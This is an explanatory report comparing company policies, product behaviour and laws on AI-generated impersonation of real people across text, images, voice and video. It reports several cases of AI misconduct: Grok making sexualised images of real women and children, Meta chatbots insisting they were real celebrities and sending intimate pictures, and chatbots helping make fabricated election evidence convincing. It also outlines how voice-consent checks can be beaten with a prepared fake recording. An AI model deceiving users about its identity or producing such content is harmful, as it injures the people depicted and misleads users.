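The constitution's rules on honesty leave room for fiction. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* discusses what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing a character or devil's advocate. Claude can write the senator's confession in the first person without lying, because both it and the user know that the speech is invented. But someone who later comes across the speech without any explanation could still be misled. Under the constitution, Claude weighs such harms using factors that don't depend on the medium,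 including how likely and severe the harm is and whether the people at risk have consented.

Anthropic's system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, have been more specific. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude.ai and its mobile apps, including past versions, but not those for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. In May 2025 the prompt for Claude Opus 4 encouraged fiction about invented characters but told the model to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures and persuasive writing that attributed invented quotations to them.

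That prompt would have ruled out the senator's monologue even with a satire label, although the current usage policy would allow it. It was also stricter than OpenAI's image rules at the time, which let ChatGPT users get a picture of the senator in an invented scene unless she had opted out. Claude's instructions discouraged a story about the same scene, so rules for text can be stricter than rules for images. Read literally, the instruction didn't cover the purchasing manager, who has more reason than a senator to want protection from invented stories.

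Developers who build products with Claude write their own system prompts, so Claude could answer the same written request differently in those products. The usage policy also says that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". A refusal from Claude therefore does not establish what Anthropic prohibits.

### How ElevenLabs checks a voice

ElevenLabs lets customers copy a voice from a recording and make it say whatever they type. Its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October 2026, covers text, images, audio, video and music that customers upload or create. An attempt to break the policy counts as a violation even if it fails. The company considers the content's purpose and circumstances when it reviews a case.

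Its most detailed safeguards are for voices. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes two checks on copying a voice, which work roughly as follows:

1. The customer uploads a recording of the voice.
2. ElevenLabs compares it with "No Go Voices", a blocklist meant to cover public officials, candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people.
3. For the other check, called Voice CAPTCHA, the customer reads aloud a script that the system has just generated.
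4. The system compares this live reading with the uploaded recording to see whether the voices match.

The statement does not specify whether the blocklist check comes first or whether every kind of copy requires the live reading.

Voice-matching systems usually convert each recording into a list of numbers that represents how the speaker sounds, and then measure how close two lists are. The system compares a recording with one other for the live reading, and with many for the blocklist. In both cases the company has to decide how close a match must be. If the blocklist accepts loose matches, it will stop people who happen to sound like a senator from copying their own voices, but if it requires very close matches, a poor recording of the real senator could get through.

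The checks protect different people. The blocklist is meant to stop anyone from copying the senator's voice from uploaded speeches. The purchasing manager is unlikely to be on it, so he depends on the live reading, which a stranger with a recording of him should fail. The friend who agreed to the birthday joke can read the script in person, but that mainly shows that the friend was there, not that the friend agreed to confess to a crime.

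OpenAI's fixed consent sentence is closer to an explicit statement of consent than a new script each time, but an impostor knows it in advance and could prepare a fake recording. A new script makes this harder, although an impostor with another voice-cloning tool might still produce the reading quickly enough. Neither method lets the speaker approve what the copy later says, whereas the owner of a Sora character could at least see and delete videos that used it.

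The blocklist applies even to audio labeled as satire. ElevenLabs has practical reasons to be strict. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that the company had suspended the user who made the robocall in President Biden's voice. But a rule that blocks every official would also block officials who want a copy of their own voice. In July 2024, Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress whose illness had damaged her speech, addressed the House using a copy of her earlier voice that ElevenLabs had made. That month the company also released voices of dead actors, including Judy Garland, under agreements with their estates. These cases required direct arrangements with the company because Garland could not have passed a live reading and Wexton might not have.

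Once a voice has been copied, ElevenLabs uses automated systems to look for content such as hate speech, scams and child sexual exploitation, and can block some of it before the audio is made. Defamation is not among the examples in its statement. The company can trace a recording to the account that made it, and it offers a free tool for checking whether audio came from its service. It has also begun adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. ElevenLabs has a form for people who think someone has copied their voice without consent, while Google's form for copied likenesses does not accept audio.

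### Assistants with preset voices

A general assistant can avoid most of these checks by offering only preset voices, as ChatGPT does. Users cannot upload a voice to copy, so the assistant doesn't need a blocklist of politicians or a way to verify who is speaking.

Preset voices also let an assistant read the satirical monologue in an actor's voice instead of the senator's. A listener who heard the introduction would know that it was a performance. Even without an introduction, the recording would not contain her voice as evidence that she said the words. An assistant that refuses to read the monologue in any voice must be objecting to something other than copying her voice.

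The disadvantage is that consent makes no difference. The friend cannot have their voice copied for the birthday joke, and someone who has lost the ability to speak cannot speak through a copy of their old voice. A service that copies voices can help both people, but it has to verify consent, and some impostors will succeed.

### One rule or several

Anthropic comes closest to stating one rule for all media. Its policy prohibits false attribution and misleading content in any form, and its rule about officials covers both written statements and synthetic media. A single rule is easier for Anthropic because its assistant mainly writes, so the company has less often had to decide whether a convincing video needs a stricter rule than a page of prose. A particular product can still have stricter instructions than the general policy, as the 2025 system prompt shows.

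OpenAI has a general policy and separate rules for each medium. It has explained some of the differences, citing the realism of video, for example.

Google and ElevenLabs each have general rules that apply to all media, but some of their protections cover only certain media. Google's complaint process covers only images and videos, and the company doesn't explain why. ElevenLabs now offers image and video generation alongside speech in *ElevenCreative*, but the checks in its election statement are for voices, and the company doesn't say there whether a politician's face needs the same protection.

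## Written rules and actual behaviour at xAI and Meta

In 2025 xAI and Meta both prohibited sexual images of real people, and journalists found both companies' products making them anyway. Readers can compare each company's written rule with what its product did, sometimes in more than one medium. A reporter who gets a forbidden picture has shown that the product broke the rule at least once, but a few such tests cannot show how often it did so or whether anyone at the company wanted it to.

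### xAI's rules on real people

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceXSI. Its assistant, Grok, works inside Musk's social network X and through a separate app and website. The acceptable use policy that xAI (2025) brought into force on 2 January 2025 banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". It also banned defamation and violations of a person's privacy or right to publicity, which is the right to control commercial uses of one's identity. The rule on pornography clearly covered pictures and video, but an erotic story about a named singer contains no likeness in the usual sense.

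The current version, dated 14 August 2026 (SpaceXSI, 2026), is more specific and bans "undressing or nudifying real persons", altering someone's likeness to show them in a sexual context, and deceptive impersonation. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, first recorded the clause on undressing on 12 July 2026, though the company may have added it earlier.

The policy also bans depicting people in a defamatory manner or in a false light, and forging documents or evidence. These rules apply to words as well as pictures, so on paper the company treats different media much alike. They cover the senator's fake confession in all four media and the press release on her letterhead. Unlike Anthropic's policy, this one has no express exception for satire.

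### Grok Imagine's video mode

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool that made still pictures from typed requests and could turn them into short videos. For The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), a reporter made a picture of Swift with her clothes on, then converted it to video using a preset labelled "spicy". The first video showed her topless, although the reporter had not asked for nudity. When the reporter asked the still-image tool for nude pictures, of Swift or of people in general, it returned blank squares.

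The video mode therefore produced sexual imagery of a celebrity that the still-image tool withheld, although the same written ban covered both. Here the video tool was less strict than the still-image tool, whereas OpenAI's rules were stricter for video.

The two requests were not equivalent, however. The reporter typed a request for nudity for the stills, while the preset supplied the suggestive element for the video. A check on what users type would catch only the first, so the different results may be due more to the preset than to the medium. The still-image tool also blocked nudity for everyone, so its refusal to undress Swift is not evidence that it recognised her as a real person.

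xAI did have some protection at the video stage. In the same tests the tool would not sexualise pictures of children, even with the preset selected, and added only ordinary movement. So the company could restrict what the preset did, at least for one group. Protecting real adults is a harder technical problem if the tool is supposed to undress invented ones, because it has to tell them apart. But in Swift's case the user had typed her name.

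Some of the preset's clips were only suggestive, while several left Swift wearing very little. A failure on the first attempt suggests that failures were not rare, but one reporter's handful of clips is too small a sample to estimate a rate for a tool that, according to Musk, had generated more than 34 million images within days. Later that month, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reported that Grok would also make pictures of celebrities in their underwear. xAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

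### Counting the edited photographs

A far larger case followed in late December 2025, when users began asking Grok's account on X to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted over 4.4 million in the next nine.

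Four studies estimated how many of these images were sexual. AI Forensics, a European research group, collected about 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes how the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account's posts for 24 hours. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, scaled up its result from a random sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days.

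| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Oh, reported by Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

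The estimates are closer than they first appear. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so about 43% of its images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. Oh's hourly figure works out to about 160,000 images a day, compared with about 200,000 for the newspaper's total. The nonprofit's share is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

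The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the nonprofit's count of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample. That count is so large that sampling error hardly affects the estimate, and the definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The estimate that 23,000 images showed children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

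None of these totals measures how many people were depicted against their will. The nonprofit did not assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so its figure may include users who edited pictures of themselves. Many people undoubtedly had not agreed. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who told Grok to delete an image because she hadn't given permission. The totals also exclude requests that Grok refused, so they don't measure how likely it was to comply.

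Public figures appeared in 6% of the images in AI Forensics' sample, and about a third of those were politicians. Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses among the women, but also people who seemed to be everyday users of X. An opt-out list for famous people would have done little to protect most of those affected, since a stranger on X could copy a photograph from the posts of someone like the purchasing manager.

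All four counts cover pictures, so they can't show whether Grok would have written the same scenes about the same people.

### Restrictions that depended on the route

On 8 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop the account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The change applied to all users, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also said it would block such images of real people for users in countries where they are illegal, as SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported.

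The restrictions had a large effect on the public account. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikini images, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than Grok's account on X did, including full nudity and sexual acts. TechSpot reported that The Verge, using free accounts in Britain, could still get sexualised edits of real women through X's apps and websites, and that Grok would still put men in bikinis.

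The same company's image tools could therefore refuse a request in one place and produce the same kind of picture in another. The public account did spread these images unusually fast, and X could argue that public pictures do more damage than private ones, but the user of a private tool can post the result a minute later. The company's rule against pornographic likenesses also made no exception for private use.

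Musk described a different rule, writing that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as quoted in The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted*. That rule would be the same on every route, but the product did not follow it.

After the January announcements, Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said that the people in them had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material that remained on the platform, which is evidence of poor removal but not necessarily of new images. In July, xAI sued a user it accused of making prohibited deepfakes, seeking compensation and a lifetime ban, according to Sostav.ru's *xAI подала в суд на пользователя за создание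 запрещенных дипфейков* (2026).

### What regulators had decided by December 2026

In June 2026, Canada's privacy regulator became the first to reach a finding when it concluded that Grok had broken privacy law by enabling people to make deepfakes without the subjects' consent (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*).

Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It called the restrictions X announced two days later "a welcome development" but continued its work. By mid-October it had begun deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom was examining X as a social network. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it warned that current law limits what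 it can do about standalone chatbots. This also made it harder for Ofcom to act on the routes that X's restrictions had missed.

Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the European Commission was still investigating on 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely tied to it.

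The US states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under state consumer protection laws on 23 November (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). The states say that Grok can still make sexual images of people without their consent (The Record, 2026, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images*). No court had ruled on the allegations by 2 December, when Popular AI (2026) examined them in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

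### Meta's celebrity chatbots

The Meta case involved both text and images in one product. Meta gave users a tool for building chatbots with their own personalities and sharing them on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In August 2025 Reuters found dozens that posed as celebrities without their permission, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift.

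Reuters tested the chatbots over several weeks. In text, the chatbots often insisted they were the real celebrities, routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. When the tester asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots posing as adults produced photorealistic images of their namesakes in lingerie or in the bath. A chatbot based on a 16-year-old actor also produced a lifelike picture of him that Meta said its tools should not have made.

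Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company allowed images of public figures but prohibited nude, intimate or sexually suggestive ones. He said it also prohibited "direct impersonation" but accepted celebrity characters labelled as parody. The intimate pictures broke the rule on images, which Stone blamed on failures of enforcement, and the unlabelled chatbots broke the rule on impersonation. Meta deleted about a dozen chatbots, including some with labels, shortly before Reuters published its report. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

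Meta's rules treated text and pictures differently. Stone cited a ban on suggestive pictures but defended labelled celebrity characters, and he mentioned no similar ban on flirtation in text. The product was permissive in both, and in this case that consistency was a sign that the safeguard on pictures had failed.

The label was also weak protection against deception, because the chatbots contradicted it in conversation. Unlike the fake monologue by the senator, which is a fixed text, a chatbot can respond to a person's doubts and then send a picture as apparent proof. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the national executive director of SAG-AFTRA, worried about the combination of a celebrity's image and words, because performers already face stalkers. A test that examined the text and the pictures separately would miss how each makes the other more believable.

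The celebrity's consent would not remove every danger. Reuters had reported earlier that month on a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties. A Meta chatbot had invited him to New York, and he died after a fall on the way there. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Her involvement in the original persona protected her control over her likeness, but it did not protect a user who believed the chatbot was a real person.

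### Muse and the demand for consent

Meta faced a different complaint in July 2026, after it released an image generator called Muse. Ray (2026), in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, reports that the Hollywood talent agency CAA called for stronger protection of people's likenesses and said it had raised concerns on behalf of its clients. CAA said that no third party, including an AI model, should use anyone's name, image, likeness, voice or creative work without "clear, documented consent".

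Meta and CAA disagree about what the rule should be. Under the policy Stone described in 2025, Meta could generate a harmless picture of an actor without asking the actor. CAA's standard would forbid even a flattering picture unless the actor had opted in. The same requirement covers everybody, and because consent must be "documented", a user's word that a friend has agreed is not enough.

CAA's list also starts with a person's name, so its standard, taken literally, would require the senator's permission for the satirical monologue as well as for the photograph, recording and video. This would treat all four media consistently, but it would give politicians a veto over written satire made with an AI tool. CAA was probably thinking of actors' careers, and it said that new technology should not harm "individuals' rights or livelihoods". A narrower rule about realistic imitations would serve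 that purpose without requiring permission for the monologue.

### Accident or design

Meta called the intimate pictures its AI produced an enforcement failure, while critics of xAI say its failures were deliberate. Firstpost quotes Clare McGlynn, a British law professor, as calling the Swift videos misogyny "by design". Virginia's lawsuit alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" for the defendants. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

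The "spicy" preset is good evidence that xAI wanted Grok to make suggestive videos, but weaker evidence that it wanted those videos to show real people, which its policy forbade. xAI may instead have sold a tool for sexual content knowing that some users would apply it to real people, and done too little to stop them. A very small safety team fits that explanation as well as it fits a deliberate plan.

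There is more direct evidence of intent for Meta's celebrity characters, because an employee built some of them. Stone said the employee had made them for product testing, but her chatbots, including some not based on celebrities, displayed data indicating more than 10 million interactions with users. Her work shows that someone at Meta chose to imitate Swift in text, but not that anyone there chose to produce the intimate pictures, which could have come from a separate image tool with a faulty filter. Outside testers see only the finished answer, so they usually can't tell whether a company intended it or a filter failed. The Oregon and Virginia lawsuits may reveal more about xAI's intent, since the states can demand internal messages about which safeguards the company considered and why it left them out.

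## Laws that distinguish text from pictures and voices

Laws distinguished between media long before AI companies did. English and American defamation law traditionally treated writing as more dangerous than speech. Most of the recent laws on AI instead restrict copied faces and voices, and leave text largely to defamation law.

### Libel and slander

Defamation in writing or another lasting form is libel, while spoken defamation is slander. Someone who sues for slander usually has to prove a financial loss, whereas courts traditionally presume that a libel did harm. One reason is permanence, as Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in a New York case in 1931: "The spoken word dissolves, but the written one abides." A printed accusation can also reach more people than a remark, and its writer has had time to reconsider it.

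Pictures and recordings can last and spread too, so courts and legislators had to decide whether to treat them as libel or slander. In 1934 the English Court of Appeal held that a talking film about Rasputin had libelled a Russian princess. English law now also treats broadcasts as libel. California's statute, however, limits libel to writing, pictures and other fixed visual representations, and defines slander to include statements made by radio or other mechanical means. An audio file of the senator's confession could therefore count as slander there, although it lasts as long as the monologue and can reach as many people.

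The difference would hardly matter to her, because slander law makes an exception for accusations of crime and she would not need to prove a financial loss. She would also have to meet the stricter test for public figures in any medium, but that is not hard if the user invented the confession.

### False text from chatbots

Two American lawsuits tested whether a company is liable when its assistant writes something false about a real person. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. The journalist realised the answer was wrong and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly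 because ChatGPT warned users about mistakes. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. The ruling depended on those facts and did not exempt chatbots from defamation law.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its assistant had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement set no legal precedent.

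In both cases the assistant presented the accusation as fact. A user who requests a fake confession knows it is false, so the confession misleads nobody until the user publishes it. Defamation law therefore gives companies more reason to worry about errors in ordinary answers than about fiction that users request.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as "AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content" that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition excludes text, however convincing. The text of a press release on a senator's letterhead is therefore not a deep fake, although a realistic picture of it arguably is.

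Article 50(4) requires people who use AI professionally to disclose their deep fakes. For an obviously satirical or artistic work, they need only acknowledge the AI content in a way that does not spoil the work. The narrower duty for text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty applies to a private person who makes a fake confession for fun.

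Article 50(2) separately requires companies that provide AI systems to mark output in all four media so that software can recognise it as artificial, as the law firm COBALT explains. Article 50 therefore treats text like the other media for hidden marks, but not for notices that people can see.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A July amendment gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that this delay did not apply to the disclosure of deep fakes.

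The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also contains the new ban on AI tools that undress people. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It covers images, video, audio and similar material that realistically depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. The regulation's introductory notes explain that a realistic voice can be enough, while cartoonish depictions fall outside the ban. An erotic story about a real adult also seems to fall outside it, because prose does not realistically reproduce a face, voice or body.

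Unlike the disclosure rules, this ban can make a company liable for what its tool can produce. A company may not offer a system intended for such material, or a general system that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Possible safeguards in the notes include training a model to refuse, filtering requests and checking outputs.

### American rights in a face, voice and name

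The right of publicity covers commercial uses of a person's identity. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a 1902 case in which New York's highest court refused to help Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters advertising flour. The state passed a law the following year, and by 2020 about 35 states recognised the right.

California's and New York's statutes protect a person's name as well as their picture and voice, so text alone can violate them. For example, a written advertisement claiming that a senator recommends a brand of coffee could do so. But California's statute covers advertising and products, and New York's covers advertising and trade, so a monologue that isn't used to sell anything usually falls outside both.

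Courts have extended the right to cover imitations. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that Ford had appropriated Bette Midler's identity by hiring a backup singer to imitate her in a commercial. A jury later awarded her $400,000. That precedent would have been relevant to the dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice, because it allows people to sue even when the voice used is someone else's. But Ford had deliberately sought an imitation, whereas OpenAI said that the actress behind Sky had used her natural voice.

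Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices, including simulated ones, to the state's law. The statute defines a likeness as an image used for commercial purposes but places no such limit on a voice. Someone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised copy of a senator's voice could therefore be liable without selling anything, although the law exempts satire and commentary that the First Amendment protects. The act also applies to distributors of tools whose primary purpose is to copy people's voices or likenesses without permission.

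The NO FAKES bill would create a national right over realistic copies of a person's voice or appearance. The version introduced in May 2026, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" in a recording, image, video or transmission, a definition that leaves out text. The right covers everyone, famous or not, and lasts at least ten years after death. Heirs who keep using it can extend it to a total of up to seventy years. The bill exempts satire, parody, commentary and news, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

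The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June (Manfredi, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*) and replaced the original text with its own, so some details may differ from the May version. The bill has not become law. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

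Cruz himself had sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours, as Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* notes. Because the act covers only visual depictions, it would apply to a fake nude photograph or video of a classmate but not to a fake sexual audio recording in her voice. The EU's new ban could apply to the tool that made the recording.

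*Is This Real?*, by the law firm Wiley, lists New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey among the states that also restrict deceptive political material. New York's law covers text as well as images, audio and video, but only if a reasonable person could not tell the material from reality. California went further by banning deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck down the ban in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

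### Denmark's bill and the British campaign

On 8 October 2026, Denmark's government introduced a bill to protect people's faces and voices, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, had seen a picture of herself turned into a video without her consent and hoped the law would take effect at the new year. The government had expected an earlier draft to take effect in July.

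That draft would have required a person's consent before anyone publicly shared a realistic imitation of them, with protection lasting until 50 years after their death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). It exempted satire, parody and social criticism, but according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), the exemption did not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A realistic satirical video of the senator could lose this exemption if enough people might believe it.

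Britain has no general right of publicity, although celebrities can sue over false endorsements. On 1 September, the government promised to consult on digital replicas (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*). In November, 5,000 members of the performers' union Equity, including Ian McKellen and Olivia Colman, published an open letter calling for legislation to give performers, politicians and the public rights over their "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*). A right over mannerisms might apply to a written parody that copies someone's turns of phrase, but the letter is aimed at "malicious digital replicas".

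### The senator's confession under each law

The table shows how these laws would apply if a user published the senator's fake confession as genuine, without her consent and without using it to sell anything. For the AI Act, the user is assumed to be acting professionally.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Monologue | Photograph | Recording | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defamation law | In force | Covered | Covered if it conveys the accusation | Covered | Covered |
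| California and New York publicity statutes | In force | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered because of the voice |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | Not covered | Not covered, because it is not intimate | Not covered | Not covered, because it is not intimate |
| NO FAKES (May version) | Bill | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
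| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | In force | Disclosure only if it informs the public and nobody takes editorial responsibility | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Denmark's proposal | Bill | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A satire label that nobody could miss would defeat the defamation claim in every medium and probably bring the piece within the exemptions in the ELVIS Act and NO FAKES. The purchasing manager could win a defamation suit more easily than the senator, but the likeness laws apply to both in the same way. The friend's agreement to the birthday joke would defeat most likeness claims. Under the May version of NO FAKES, though, a licence must be signed and describe the intended use, so a casual "yes" might not be enough.

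### Where companies go beyond the law

Laws directly led X to block certain images of real people in countries where those images are illegal. The EU's ban also gives every company that offers an assistant in Europe a legal reason to prevent realistic sexual images, audio and video of real people, but not sexual text about adults.

Law is a weaker explanation for refusing the senator's confession outright. Most of these laws penalise the person who publishes a fake, whereas a refusal stops the user from making one. NO FAKES would also protect the makers of general tools. Under the May version, a company would be liable for offering a tool only if the tool is mainly designed for unauthorised replicas of specific people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. S&P Global (2026) reports that major technology firms support the bill, and this protection may help explain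 why.

OpenAI's block on public figures in Sora was stricter than these laws required because it made no exception for labelled satire. ElevenLabs' blocklist is stricter in the same way, although a law like Tennessee's poses more legal risk to a company whose product copies voices. New AI laws also cannot explain every limit. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to preset voices in September 2023, six months before Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, though the Midler case had already made copying voices a legal risk.

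Companies have also been stricter than the law on text. Anthropic's 2025 instruction to avoid creative writing about named public figures ruled out fiction that American law plainly allows.

In other cases, company rules may have been too loose. When Sora launched, OpenAI did not require consent for videos of the dead, but a California law already restricted realistic replicas of dead celebrities in videos and sound recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. The law exempts satire, so some clips of Robin Williams might have been legal and others not. OpenAI's opt-out rule for pictures of public figures could cause a similar problem in Denmark if the final law keeps the draft's consent requirement. A user who followed the rule could still break the law by posting a realistic picture of a Danish politician, even a clearly labelled one, unless it was satire or criticism.

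## What outside tests of deployed assistants found

Company rules and laws do not guarantee how an assistant will respond to a request. Several outside organisations have tested finished products by sending them requests and counting the answers, as reporters did on a smaller scale with Grok and Meta's chatbots. Most of these tests concerned false claims in elections or the news, and only some involved real people. None sent matched requests for text, images, audio and video, so a difference between two results could just as easily come from the task, the claims or the product as from the medium.

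### Disputing a false claim and picturing it

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* in August 2026. Its researchers had spent about six months testing popular AI products on familiar falsehoods about American elections, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens.

For the text part of the test, the researchers posed as people who sympathised with the conspiracy theories, borrowing details from the profiles of real election deniers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six chatbots disputed the claims, even under pressure. Lawrence Norden, one of the brief's seven authors, said this surprised him because chatbots tend to agree with their users (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information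 Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). However, half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing one election worker, but wrongly added that ballots are only counted when party observers are present.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, got a similar result in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) draws on 2,400 answers from six models, 600 of them to leading questions about disputed claims. In English, no model affirmed the false claims in more than 4% of its answers, or about two in 50. The institute asked each question only once, whereas the Brennan Center kept pressing. The institute also reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.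 The similar results suggest that the models themselves reject these claims, without much help from such safeguards.

The Brennan Center's results for other media were much worse. Every tool it tried produced some convincing fakes. They included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and a raid on people registering voters.

These results show a gap in the safeguards, but they don't show that any company treats the same request differently in text and pictures. In text, the researchers asked about a claim, while in the other media they asked for fabricated evidence of it. A chatbot can correct a user who asks about noncitizen voting, but an image generator on its own can only make the picture, change it or refuse. The products also differed. Claude mainly writes, while Runway, one of the tools in the second part, makes images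 and video. A closer text equivalent of the fake memo would be a request to type out its text, which would resemble the press release on the senator's letterhead.

In one part of the study, the researchers asked chatbots to help make fabricated content as convincing as possible, and all of them did. Most stopped helping when the researchers asked for a hundred prompts to use in other tools, but Grok wrote them. The chatbots were therefore firmer in disputing falsehoods than in refusing to help fake the evidence, even though both tasks produced only text.

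### Unrequested officials and partial refusals

The Brennan Center's examples mostly involved ballots, documents and polling places rather than particular people. But Norden told Hendrix that the tools often made pictures more convincing by adding things nobody had asked for, including government seals and real officials. Because the user's request doesn't name these officials, only a check on the output could catch this, as with GPT-4o's unprompted imitation of its users' voices. An official added this way suffers the same harm as the senator, although the user may never have heard of that official.

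According to Ahmed, the tools also often made most of what the researchers had asked for but left out the incriminating detail without saying so. For example, Runway replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail. This gave little protection because another company's tool could reverse the change.

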